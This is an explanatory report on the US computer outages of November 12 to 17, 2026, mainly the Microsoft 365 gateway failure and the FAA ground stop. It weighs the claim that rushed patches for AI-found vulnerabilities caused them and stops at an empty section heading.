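# The US technology outages of November 2026 and the claim that rushed patches for AI-found flaws caused them

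## The week of outages and the terms needed to follow it

Between November 12 and November 17, 2026, a run of computer failures in the United States interrupted office email, air travel, bank payments, phone services, hotel bookings and the classified network of an intelligence agency. They hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, the hotel group Marriott, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The causes are in dispute. Wall Street executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress in private that the failures came from hurried fixes for security flaws that AI models had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that account from a newspaper, The Washington Sun, which got it from three unnamed people.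 In public, the organisations mostly gave other causes, including a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, an internal update at Apple and the replacement of old wiring at the FAA.

The private account, called the patching claim from here on, has some public support. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as saying in a television interview that some NSA systems had failed to restart properly after patching. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that, a week after the outages, chief executive Brian Moynihan blamed AI-driven security patching for recent glitches at banks. Clayton was speaking only about the NSA and Moynihan only about banks, so neither remark covers Microsoft, the FAA or United. The patching claim could well be true of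 some outages and false of others.

### The outages in order

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a blog post by a writer who covers software failures, lists the week's outages by day but doesn't give clock times. The times in the table come from other reports, and a dash marks a time they don't give. All times are US Eastern.

| Day | Organisation | Start and end | Service lost | Length |
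|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu, Nov 12 | Microsoft | 11:20 a.m. Thursday to 11:10 a.m. Friday | Outlook email; also Teams, Copilot, SharePoint, OneDrive and other Microsoft 365 services | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| Fri, Nov 13 | FAA | Friday afternoon; end — | Airline departures nationwide | More than 4 hours |
| Mon, Nov 16 | United Airlines | — | Pilots' apps for crew messages and final aircraft weights; delays to departures | About 90 minutes |
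| Mon, Nov 16 | JPMorgan Chase | — | Online banking and Zelle transfers between accounts; knock-on delays at other banks | — |
| Tue, Nov 17 | NSA | Tuesday; mostly normal by Friday, Nov 20 | NSANet, the internal network for classified information | About 3 days |
| Tue, Nov 17 | Apple | Tuesday morning; end — | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare; problems with iCloud and Apple Pay | — |
| Tue, Nov 17 | Marriott | About 9:17 a.m. to later the same day | Sign-in and booking on the website and app | Under a day |

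The lengths in the last column measure different things. Microsoft's figure runs from the first failures to the end of the impact on customers, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of Microsoft's final report. Individual customers could recover sooner; Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reported that his own email came back after nearly 18 hours. Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until late on Friday evening, almost 36 hours after it began. The FAA's four hours, a figure from The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), cover only the ground stop, the order that kept departing flights on the ground, and not the travel disruption that followed.

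Even the severity of the NSA's outage is uncertain. Toropin and Tucker (2026), in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*, reported that NSANet was offline on the Tuesday, but the agency admitted only to "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance. For the shorter outages, either the start or the end is better documented. Ata (2026), in *Marriott customers report widespread login and booking problems on website and app*, gave the start of Marriott's problems to the minute. The only evidence of when they ended is the company's statement later that day that it had fixed the problem, reported in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). The 90-minute figure for United's outage comes from press accounts, including Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*.

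The count of seven is also somewhat arbitrary. Hochstein counted nine incidents because he included failures on November 13 at Workday, whose software handles payroll and timekeeping for other employers, and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The press and the public compiled the list afterwards from failures visible enough to make the news, rather than choosing a set of companies in advance and counting how many failed. That makes it harder to judge how unusual the week was.

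The series is sometimes dated from Wednesday, November 11. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press overview published two weeks later, put the Microsoft outage on that day. Microsoft (2026) dated it to November 12 in its post-incident report, the written account a company gives of what failed and why. Time zones cannot explain the difference, because it was November 12 or later everywhere on earth when the failures began.

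*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's preliminary report, which mentions a separate issue "from the day before", Wednesday, November 11. That issue had taken nearly 14% of the capacity of the affected group of servers out of service, which contributed to Thursday's outage. But Microsoft counts the impact on customers only from 11:20 a.m. on Thursday, so Wednesday's issue was at most a precondition of the first outage. The Associated Press date is probably a mistake, and November 12 is the better starting point.

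### Vulnerabilities, patches and upgrades

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its settings that an attacker could use to break in or do damage. Examples include a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database and a server that still accepts its factory-set password. Software with a vulnerability usually works well for ordinary users, often for years, which is why such mistakes persist. An AI-found flaw is a vulnerability that an AI model discovered, whether or not a person later confirmed it.

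A patch is a change to software that fixes a vulnerability or other defect. Even when a patch changes only a few lines, the program often has to restart before the change takes effect, and other programs may rely on the old behaviour, including the defect. An upgrade replaces hardware or software with a newer version. People upgrade for speed, for new features, because the manufacturer has stopped supporting the old version, or to replace old equipment, such as a forty-year-old cable. Sometimes they also upgrade for security.

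The difference between a patch and an upgrade matters because the claim is about patches, but most of the organisations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong, Stanciuc wrote, citing The Wall Street Journal. Replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable is an upgrade, so if that work caused the FAA's network failure, the failure doesn't support the claim unless someone can show that a security flaw prompted the work.

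Other public explanations are too vague to classify. Apple's "internal update" could have been a patch, an upgrade or a routine change of settings. The NSA's "scheduled routine maintenance" doesn't sound like a patch or an upgrade, but according to Clayton it included patches for PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Vague wording from a press office therefore doesn't rule out patching, but it isn't evidence of patching either.

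The patching claim is true of a particular outage only if four conditions are met. A deliberate change must have set off the failure, rather than, for example, a worn-out part. That change must have been a patch for a vulnerability. An AI model must have found the vulnerability, since people were finding flaws and botching the patches long before AI could find them. And haste must have mattered, meaning that the same patch would have gone in safely if the staff had taken their usual care. Evidence for one condition is easy to mistake for evidence for all four, and the last is the hardest to establish from outside.

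### How an organisation normally installs a change

"Usual care" is fairly standard across large organisations, for both patches and upgrades. Engineers first test the change on a copy of the system that no customer depends on. They check that ordinary tasks still work, and for a busy service they also run a load test, which uses simulated traffic to see how the changed software behaves under heavy use. The copy never quite matches the original, so tests can miss defects. According to Constantin, Microsoft load-tested the update behind its outage mainly on machines with fewer processor cores than its newer servers, where the defect was worse.

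The change is then scheduled for an agreed time slot, often called a maintenance window, when few people use the system, the right staff are on duty, and users have been warned. These slots are typically at night or at a weekend, and they are limited. When many changes are waiting, an organisation has to delay some or put several into the same slot. If something breaks after several changes are made together, the engineers must first work out which one caused the problem.

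In a staged rollout, which Microsoft calls "flighting", staff install a change on a few machines first and on the rest only if those keep working. A bad change then harms a small share of users, and someone can stop it before it spreads. The method works best when faults appear quickly and there are many interchangeable machines. It helps much less with a fault that stays hidden until traffic peaks, and it is of little use for a central component if the organisation has only one.

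The remaining safeguard is rollback, which means undoing the change. Staff keep the old version and return to it if the new one causes problems. This is easy an hour after the change but can be very hard months later, when other work depends on it. Microsoft ran into this difficulty with a defect that dated from July. A company executive wrote that the normal rollback methods could not remove it quickly.

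Postponing or reversing a security patch is riskier than doing the same with an upgrade, which only loses an organisation some convenience. Without the patch, a vulnerability stays open, and attackers often know about it because they can compare the old software with the patched version and see what was fixed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and because attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities. His remark makes the haste alleged in the patching claim plausible in general, but it does not show which of the November changes, if any, skipped a test.

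All these precautions are weaker on a legacy system, meaning old hardware or software that is still in use and often hard to test, change or replace. There may be no spare copy to test on. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, the people who understood the system may have retired, and other systems may depend on it in ways no one wrote down. *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) described ageing American computer systems that were designed without today's threats in mind and that businesses will struggle to upgrade as AI keeps finding serious vulnerabilities.

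A computer system's age is sometimes an alternative explanation to patching, because an old system can collapse under ordinary traffic when no patch is involved, but age can also be the reason a patch fails. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told reporters that "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems" had overwhelmed them. He did not say whether the new technology was patches, upgrades or something else.

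### Three ways AI could be involved

Whether AI caused the outages depends on what the AI is supposed to have done. It could have found flaws that people then patched. In that case, the AI model never touched the system that failed. Staff decided what to install and how fast, and the failure came from the patch or from how they installed it. The evidence to look for is a link between a particular patch and a flaw that someone credits an AI model with finding.

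Alternatively, an AI model could have written the faulty code. This is a natural suspicion because programmers now use such models widely. It concerns who or what made the mistake, and the code could be for a new feature unrelated to security. To confirm it, an organisation would have to trace the defect to the lines that caused it and then establish where those lines came from.

A third possibility is that an AI system operated the service badly, for instance when directing traffic or changing settings. The question would then be what the system did during the outage, which the organisation's logs should record.

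The patching claim is only about AI as a finder of flaws. Much of the November coverage did not distinguish this from other ways AI might have been involved. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) attributed the outages to AI in its headline, but the article described organisations overwhelming their own systems with defensive updates. The Washington Post stated that there was no indication of AI involvement in the incidents, on the same day that Forlini wrote of AI's "significant, if unexpected, role". The two statements may be compatible. The Post had just noted that security researchers, many of them using AI tools, had disclosed an unusual number of vulnerabilities in October. Its denial is therefore best read as being about AI in the failing systems or AI used by attackers, while Forlini was writing about the discovery of flaws.

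The categories overlap when an AI model finds a vulnerability and also drafts a faulty patch for it. A hacker might also use AI to break into a system and bring it down, but that would be a cyberattack, which is a separate explanation from the patching claim and needs different evidence.

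## The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft has explained its outage in more detail than any other organisation hit that week. It released a preliminary account on November 15 and the final one, *Post Incident Report* (2026), on November 20. Both trace the outage to a defect in a software fix that the company had begun installing on its own servers in July.

The failure centred on Exchange Online, which stores and delivers email for organisations that subscribe to Microsoft 365. From 11:20 a.m. Eastern on Thursday, November 12, most users could not reach their mailboxes, whether they used Outlook on a computer, in a browser or on a phone. Within about an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems to Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failing services, according to Spiker (2026) in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*.

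Other services failed mainly where they depended on Exchange Online. Most people could not open Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Teams had trouble with calendars and search, but its chats and meetings worked for most of the disruption, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) noted. Some protections against malicious email also weakened. A tool that removes dangerous messages after delivery ran late because it couldn't get current threat data, and some users could open links without the usual safety check.

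### How long it lasted

Press accounts of the outage's length range from half a day to several days. WinFuture's *Microsoft-Ausfall* (2026), a German report, put the recovery at about twelve hours, while Tangermann wrote of "days without access to core Microsoft services". The timeline below, in US Eastern time, combines details from EconoTimes, 365Fanatic and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reprinted the preliminary report.

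| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins installing the faulty fix |
| Wed, Nov 11 | Nearly 14% of the gateway servers' capacity is out of service |
| Wed, Nov 11, about 8:20 p.m. | Teams traffic moves to the servers that Exchange Online uses |
| Thu, Nov 12, 11:20 a.m. | Customers start losing access to email |
| Thu, Nov 12, by about 1:20 p.m. | More than 80% of the servers have stopped responding |
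| Fri, Nov 13, 2:20 a.m. | Engineers start installing a correction |
| Fri, Nov 13, 9:17 a.m. | Outlook in the browser works normally worldwide |
| Fri, Nov 13, 11:10 a.m. | Microsoft's count of the impact on customers ends |
| Fri, Nov 13, 11:15 p.m. | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The main failure therefore lasted just under 24 hours. It lasted longer than twelve hours, because engineers didn't begin installing the fix until fifteen hours in. It lasted "days" only if that includes Friday afternoon and evening, when Microsoft was monitoring the repaired servers and working through a backlog of delayed email. EconoTimes reported that some customers and regions were still recovering when the status notices changed to "restored" late on Friday.

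Email systems normally return a message to its sender if they cannot deliver it in time. Microsoft extended the limit from 24 to 48 hours so that backlogged messages would not be returned. It wrote "No mail was lost" in the summary of its final report, but admitted further down that some messages to personal mailboxes unused for more than 30 days had expired undelivered and that their senders had received failure notices. According to WinFuture, Microsoft did not say how many messages were lost.

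Microsoft's early public notices were less reliable than its later reports. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, recorded that at 10:40 a.m. on Thursday Microsoft announced it was investigating a problem with Teams in North America. At 12:09 p.m. it announced that the Teams problem was over, but it later reported that Exchange Online had been failing for 49 minutes by then. The Teams problem may have been an early symptom of the larger failure, since Teams had moved to the same servers the evening before, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

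### The chain of failure

The servers that failed make up what Microsoft calls its networking gateway. They receive connections from users' devices and pass each one to the right service, so a mailbox can be intact but unreachable if the gateway stops working. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix for the Windows software on these servers. It made the fix only for the gateway, and ordinary Windows computers did not receive the defect.

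Constantin explained that the defect caused lock contention. A lock stops two tasks from changing the same data at once by making other tasks wait while one uses it. The waits are too short to notice on a quiet server, but on a busy one, so many tasks can be waiting that the processor spends much of its time managing them, and unfinished requests fill the memory. Here the contention used up the processor and memory until the server stopped responding. Newer machines fared worse because they have more processor cores, so more tasks run at once and compete for the lock.

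For more than three months, the load never rose high enough to cause visible trouble. But by Wednesday, November 11, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. If the remaining servers shared the traffic evenly, each had about 16% more to handle than usual. That evening, Teams traffic moved from an alternate gateway to the primary one, which also carries Exchange Online, in what Office Watch described as a routine, automatic move. The load then reached its North American peak during Thursday's working day. Microsoft says healthy servers would have coped with all three conditions together.

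The evening rerouting may also explain why some accounts date the outage to November 11. *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026), a Bloomberg article published by Deccan Chronicle, says the system malfunctioned when Microsoft rerouted traffic that day. Microsoft did reroute the traffic that Wednesday in US time zones, but customers lost their email about 15 hours later.

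After the first servers locked up, a safety mechanism made the outage worse. Microsoft's software automatically reroutes traffic from servers that stop responding to those still working. This helps when a few machines fail for unrelated reasons, but here the working servers had the same defect. The extra traffic made them lock up too, which sent still more traffic to the rest. With 80% of the servers down, each remaining server would have received five times its usual load if normal traffic had been split evenly. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft attributed the extra load at this stage to the rerouting, not to an overall increase in use.

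Barriers between regions should have kept the failure from spreading around the world, but they did not work, and Microsoft had not explained why when it issued the preliminary report. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner because they could move their traffic to other servers. Exchange Online was too large to move, so email could not recover until the gateway did.

Restarting the servers did not solve the problem, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Engineers had to find a months-old defect and then write an update that restored the earlier code. They had to restart each affected server twice, once before installing the update and once to activate it. They worked in batches, beginning with Asia-Pacific and then Europe.

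### The safeguards that failed

The load test before release was the best chance to catch the defect. Microsoft's engineers ran it mainly on less powerful machines and simulated traffic that differed from what customers generate. A test on the newest servers, with a realistic mix of Teams and Exchange traffic, would have been much more likely to expose the contention.

A staged rollout could not easily make up for that gap. It reveals faults while only a few machines have the new software, but this fault stayed hidden even after all of them had it. By November the usual rollback tools were of no use either, because the change was too old to reverse quickly.

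Microsoft's planned repairs are mostly meant to contain such a failure. By the end of 2026 it intends to change how it distributes traffic and to keep Teams' fallback moves within one region, WinFuture reported. By the end of March 2027 it plans to give services separate gateway capacity, so that an overload in one does not spread to the others. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage*, described reported plans for larger changes aimed at dealing with major outages within an hour.

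### Whether a rushed security patch was to blame

Microsoft revised its explanation twice in a week. On Friday, November 13, before either report came out, the company blamed "an earlier network capacity upgrade" whose effects had surfaced after a recent network change, Millward reported. Two days later it blamed a software fix instead. Its explanation for the missing 14% of capacity also changed, from an unrelated issue the day before in the preliminary report to planned maintenance in the final one. Both descriptions could be accurate if the maintenance ran into trouble, but Microsoft is describing its own mistake. In every version, the faulty work came well before the outage.

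The defect had been on the servers since July, so neither Microsoft's record security update in October nor a hurried patch in November could have introduced it. A November patch could at most have helped activate it. This is a serious problem for the usual form of the patching claim, that patches rushed out in November caused the outage.

Of the three conditions behind the activation, only the planned maintenance could plausibly have involved security patches. The other two were peak traffic and a routine transfer of Teams traffic, neither of which is a patch. Operators often take servers out of service to install security patches and restart them. By Clayton's account, the NSA's "scheduled routine maintenance" included patches. Microsoft's could have as well, but there is no evidence that it did. EconoTimes reported Microsoft's view that the loss of capacity would not have caused the outage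 by itself, so security patching would have been a contributing factor at most.

The other possibility is that the July change was itself a security fix. It corrected something, but it supports the patching claim only if it corrected a vulnerability. Microsoft's preliminary report and the summary of its final one give no purpose for the fix. The gateway handles connections from the open internet, so Microsoft would have good reason to close a security hole in it quickly. But a vulnerability in Windows itself would normally call for a patch for all Windows users, and this fix was for the gateway alone. That makes a performance or reliability problem somewhat more likely, although the fix could have been for a vulnerability found only in the gateway.

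No one has publicly credited an AI model with finding whatever the July fix corrected. The fix's date doesn't rule out an AI discovery, since AI models were finding flaws in large numbers before November. Microsoft's denials don't rule it out either. The final report includes the sentence "This change was not caused by AI tooling", which most naturally means that no AI tool wrote or installed the faulty change. The sentence would still be true if an engineer had written the code by hand in response to an AI-found flaw.

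The company's earlier statement that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" is broader. Taken literally, it would rule out a security fix as the cause. But "cyber" may have meant only a cyberattack, which people already suspected. *Was the Microsoft 365 outage a hack?* (Parmar, 2026), published the same day, reported that Microsoft had found no signs of an attack.

The evidence for haste is weaker still. Microsoft's engineers load-tested the July fix, and it then ran for more than three months, far longer than most trial periods. They chose the wrong test machines, but people can make that kind of mistake without rushing. Showing that haste mattered would require finding a deadline that made the engineers skip a more realistic test, and no published account describes one.

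Microsoft's report therefore supports the explanation that an unlucky combination of ordinary conditions exposed an old defect. It doesn't support either of the ways a security patch could still be responsible, but it doesn't rule them out. Stanciuc relayed an account in which bank executives and NSA officials blamed rushed patches. They would know most about their own systems, and nothing in that account suggests they had inside knowledge of Microsoft's gateway. Microsoft could largely settle the matter by disclosing what the July fix was for and what maintenance it was doing on November 11.

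## The nationwide ground stop of November 13

The FAA's network failed on the afternoon of Friday, November 13, a little over four hours after Microsoft's customers had their email back. Almost everything known about the Microsoft outage comes from Microsoft, whereas the FAA, the contractor that runs its network and the manufacturer of the device involved have each given an account of the ground stop. Members of the House and Senate have also questioned officials in public. The accounts differ on whose mistake it was, but nobody disputes that the trouble began while the contractor was replacing old communications equipment.

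### Nearly five hours without departures

The failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern, according to the FAA's question-and-answer page *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the agency's 22 en route centres, regional facilities whose controllers direct planes at high altitude. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a ground stop, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). It was only the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years and the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

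The signals were intermittent, and controllers had trouble with both their primary and backup lines, so they could not count on seeing a plane on radar or reaching its pilot by radio. Holding departures kept the number of planes in the air from growing while technicians looked for the cause.

Counts of the disruption vary because they measure different things. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), a Reuters report, gave more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. According to Hanson, the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations and cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) repeated a news agency's figure of about 18,000 cancellations. The FAA's page dates from November 15, so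 its count may miss some later cancellations. But Inquisitr's figure probably includes delays, since Reuters gave almost the same number for disrupted flights of every kind.

### A network of copper and fibre

The network that failed was the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI), which links radar sites, radio sites and control centres across the country. L3Harris, a Florida defence and communications company, has run it since 2002. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reported that the company also owns the network. The FAA therefore depends on L3Harris both to keep its communications working and to find out why they fail. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that L3Harris had collected billions of dollars for this work and that the agency had no easy alternatives.

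Parts of the network use technology from the 1980s. An old telephone circuit reserves a fixed share of the line for each connection, even when nobody is using it. A modern network cuts data into packets, labels each one with a destination and sends them over a shared line. When L3Harris replaces copper wire with fibre-optic cable, it installs a device that lets the older parts of the network communicate with the newer ones.

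The device at the centre of the ground stop came from Juniper Networks, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns. Officials call it a router, a machine that passes data between parts of a network. According to Reuters, HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, objected that it was a "Circuit to Packet" platform, not a router. The distinction matters more to HPE, which sells routers, than to the cause of the failure, because either kind of device sends its own messages into the network and a technician can set up either kind wrongly.

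By November this was familiar work. L3Harris wrote in its first statement, issued the day after the ground stop, that it had completed more than 70% of the planned conversion from copper to fibre (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). According to Inquisitr, officials said that technicians had installed the same Juniper devices at least 68 times before without problems. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford called the replacement of about 2,000 Cisco routers, made between 2001 and 2006, "ordinary course-of-business stuff".

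A half-finished conversion creates its own hazard, however, because new devices have to exchange messages with machines about twenty years older until the last old router is gone. Each site that switches over adds another place where old and new equipment connect.

### From El Dorado to the control centres

On October 21, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a Juniper device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford told a House subcommittee on December 1 that the contractor returned on November 13 and ran into more trouble. Officials described the technician on the November visit as an Air Force veteran who had done the same job on the FAA's network many times.

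This time the new fibre-optic line had a fault, which the technician didn't know about, and the connection was too unstable for him to configure the device properly. In Bedford's words, he "ultimately forced it through". It isn't clear what that involved. He might, for example, have overridden a warning or left the device running after a check had failed.

Bedford testified that the forced change set off "a cascading event on a backup copper line". The site still had its old copper connection as a backup for the fibre. Without a stable fibre link, the device most likely sent its messages over the copper and so into the oldest part of the network. Bedford did not explain that step in the testimony reported by NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

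Roughly 1,000 of these messages, each a connection attempt, arrived every four to five seconds. Burke reported that Duffy said in a television interview that the newer routers had kept working and the old Cisco equipment had failed. As it failed, the instability spread to centres hundreds of miles from Arkansas.

Early findings pointed to two sources of the flood, the radio site in El Dorado and radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both. Disconnecting two sites is a much simpler repair than Microsoft had to make, and most of the nearly five hours was probably spent finding them. In Associated Press' *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026), Duffy complained that the contractor could have ended the disruption earlier by locating the problem sooner.

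### How one device can flood a network

Routers carry data and also exchange short messages about which neighbouring routers are working and which destinations each one can reach. A device that has just come online sends a connection request and repeats it if it gets no reply. When a network is working properly, these messages take up very little of its capacity.

On a faulty line, replies arrive late, damaged or not at all, so the device keeps sending its request. Engineers usually program equipment to wait longer after each failure, but a device without that precaution, or with the wrong settings, can repeat the same request indefinitely.

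Messages can also multiply as they travel. Some are broadcast, meaning they go to every machine on the network instead of one, and each router that receives a broadcast passes copies to its neighbours. If every router passed a copy to three others, a single message would produce 243 copies at the fifth step. Where the links form a loop, copies can return to a router that has already handled them and be forwarded again, so the flood can continue even if the original device stops sending.

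At El Dorado's reported rate of 1,000 connection attempts in four or five seconds, the network was receiving 200 to 250 a second, which is not much for modern equipment. But a router from 2001 has a slow processor. It can often forward ordinary data with hardly any processing, while it has to read and check each connection request and prepare a reply. When it falls behind, it may also answer its healthy neighbours late, and they may then treat it as failed and start sending connection requests of their own. This would explain why links across the country repeatedly dropped and came back instead of staying down.

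Investigators have not said publicly which of these effects did the most damage. Duffy described a "loop of data", which suggests messages were circulating. An unnamed person familiar with the incident told Burke that the Juniper device's broadcasting feature should have been off because the device was communicating with 20-year-old Cisco routers. Both descriptions fit a device that sent too many messages into a network that then repeated them.

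The failure resembles the previous day's cascade at Microsoft, but there, requests from real customers overloaded the servers. The FAA network's own equipment generated much of the traffic that overwhelmed its routers, and that traffic carried no useful information.

### The dispute over whose mistake it was

The official explanation became more specific over about three weeks. On the evening of November 13, the FAA mentioned only "communication issues" at several centres. The next day, officials blamed an equipment problem during a network upgrade, as NPR's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026) reported, and Duffy said the cause was either a contractor's error or faulty equipment. Those possibilities implicated two companies, L3Harris and HPE, and each has since defended its own part.

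HPE says its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". If so, the hardware was not at fault, and L3Harris was responsible for the settings.

L3Harris (2026) gave a fuller explanation in a second statement on November 30, the evening before Bedford testified. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, "compounded" after a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit, and said the problem had gone undetected through years of testing. The statement did not mention El Dorado, a technician or a forced installation.

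Bedford put more weight on the forced installation and the faulty fibre line. Duffy was blunter about the contractor a day later, telling a Senate subcommittee, "This was our vendor's error". He blamed L3Harris for how it had configured the router and for monitoring the network poorly.

These explanations could all be true. If two machines work together under most settings but fail under one, "incompatible" and "misconfigured" describe the same fault. HPE's statement would also be true, because a device that follows a bad setting is working as configured.

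The best evidence for such a combined explanation comes from a laboratory test. Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026) quotes a CNN report of November 24, in which a source familiar with the FAA's investigation said that investigators had recreated the failure and found an overlooked setting that affected how the new router worked with the decades-old ones. Reproducing a fault is stronger evidence than reconstructing it from memory and logs, but the public knows of this test only through one unnamed source.

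The setting may explain why the device's messages did so much harm once they reached the old routers, and the faulty line may explain why this happened in El Dorado and not during the earlier installations. In those installations, the fibre presumably worked, so the device did not need to keep requesting a connection.

It remains in dispute whether this was one person's error or a weakness that L3Harris had built into multiple sites. The most useful evidence comes from Texas, where MPR News reported that another router, installed a few weeks earlier, "also acted up". This is probably the Amarillo equipment that the FAA identified as the second source of the flood, although the MPR report doesn't name the town. If so, some of the flood came from a device whose installation no one was forcing through that afternoon.

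The Texas router may have been only reacting to the disturbance from Arkansas. Even then, the weakness extended beyond one technician or one bad cable. The Texas malfunction also qualifies the officials' claim about 68 trouble-free installations. Perhaps they meant that the devices were installed smoothly, which would not show that all of them kept working.

The companies also contradict each other about the permanent repair. L3Harris wrote that it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change. HPE said the next day that it had received no such request, according to Inquisitr. L3Harris could have meant Cisco, which has not commented, but it would be odd to request new software for routers that the FAA is getting rid of. The request may not have reached the right people at HPE.

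A 2009 outage doesn't help L3Harris's case. A technician from Harris, one of the two companies that later merged to form L3Harris, misconfigured an FTI router in Los Angeles. The outage affected 129 air traffic facilities, according to the CNN report, and delayed 820 flights, according to Hanson. So the FAA and its contractor had known for 17 years that a mistake on one router could disrupt flights across the country.

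### The checks before the installation

Several things about the El Dorado job look careless by the usual standards for installing a change. One is the timing, since the flood began on a Friday afternoon, a busy time for air travel, not long after the technician turned the device on.

The first attempt had failed more than three weeks before the return visit, which was reason enough to test the fibre line before trying again. Either nobody tested it or the test missed the fault. Bedford said the technician did not know about the problem, but he did not explain why.

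The 68 earlier installations amounted to a staged rollout, but they gave false reassurance, much like the months without trouble after Microsoft's July fix. The hidden condition here seems to have been a faulty line, and successful installations on good lines could not show how the device would behave on a faulty one.

CNN's report raised the question of whether the FAA had also weakened its own supervision. At least six FAA employees used to take part in a job of this kind. Now often only one does, a liaison who schedules the work but doesn't approve it, and the agency has four such liaisons nationwide. A source told CNN that the Trump administration had tried to speed up maintenance by removing a review in which local managers and technicians chose the least disruptive time for a job and worked out what could go wrong.

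The union says no such review took place before the El Dorado installation. It has an interest in arguing for more FAA staff, but the hour of the installation fits its complaint.

At the Senate hearing, Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that the department should supervise contractors at every step. Duffy said the department did oversee its contractors, but "not to the level we should have", and that it had struggled to hire people with the right skills. He added that the government paid L3Harris well to do the work properly.

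Shortly after he testified, his department asked its inspector general, an internal watchdog, to investigate the company. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) quotes Duffy's memo, which alleges "potential misrepresentations" about testing before deployment, installation quality and network monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs. Those logs could show whether anyone had tested the new device with the old Cisco routers, under the settings used in El Dorado, before deploying it.

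### The pause and the request for 50 billion dollars

On November 17, *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Router Installations Following Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that lawmakers wanted more testing before the upgrades continued. The same day, *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the FAA had decided to pause its installation of Juniper routers.

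The agency also acted on the routers already in service, but reports differ on what it did. Moon (2026), in *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, wrote that it had disabled the other 68. According to Hanson, it switched off only the function that had caused the flooding, on more than 60 devices. Hanson's version is more plausible, because disabling the devices would have cut off dozens of sites or left them dependent on their backup lines. His version also fits the theory that a setting was at fault.

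A similar flood could overwhelm any old router that stays in place during the pause, so the FAA has to weigh that risk against the risk of installing more new devices.

The administration concluded that the whole air traffic system needed replacing sooner. Days before the ground stop, it had been seeking $30 billion for the replacement. By November 16 it was asking for $50 billion, on top of the $12.5 billion that Congress had approved in 2025. If the starting point was $30 billion, the request grew by two thirds, although several reports say it nearly doubled.

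At the House hearing, lawmakers of both parties asked Bedford for an itemised account. When Representative Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, asked why the figure had risen by $20 billion in five days, Bedford replied that that was "above my pay grade". Other lawmakers noted that the FAA had not yet spent billions of dollars of its earlier funding. Bedford answered that about $3.5 billion of it was for later expenses, such as buildings for the new equipment, and that other large bills were not yet due. He said the agency most urgently needed $10 billion for items including a new software platform and a secure digital architecture. He said these could prevent outages like the one on November 13.

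Bedford has a point, because the old Cisco routers were what failed. If L3Harris had already replaced them all, the same flood might have done little harm. But the failure happened while old equipment was being replaced, on a line that the contractor had not checked well enough. A larger budget would pay for more installations of this kind, and each would need the care that the El Dorado job seems to have lacked. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Duffy conceded the shortcomings in oversight while defending the request.

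The money also gives officials a reason to emphasise the system's age. President Trump called it "ancient" and said he took no responsibility for the ground stop. Bedford accepted responsibility for the failure but also told the House subcommittee that the system had been "broken for 25 years".

### The search for a security patch

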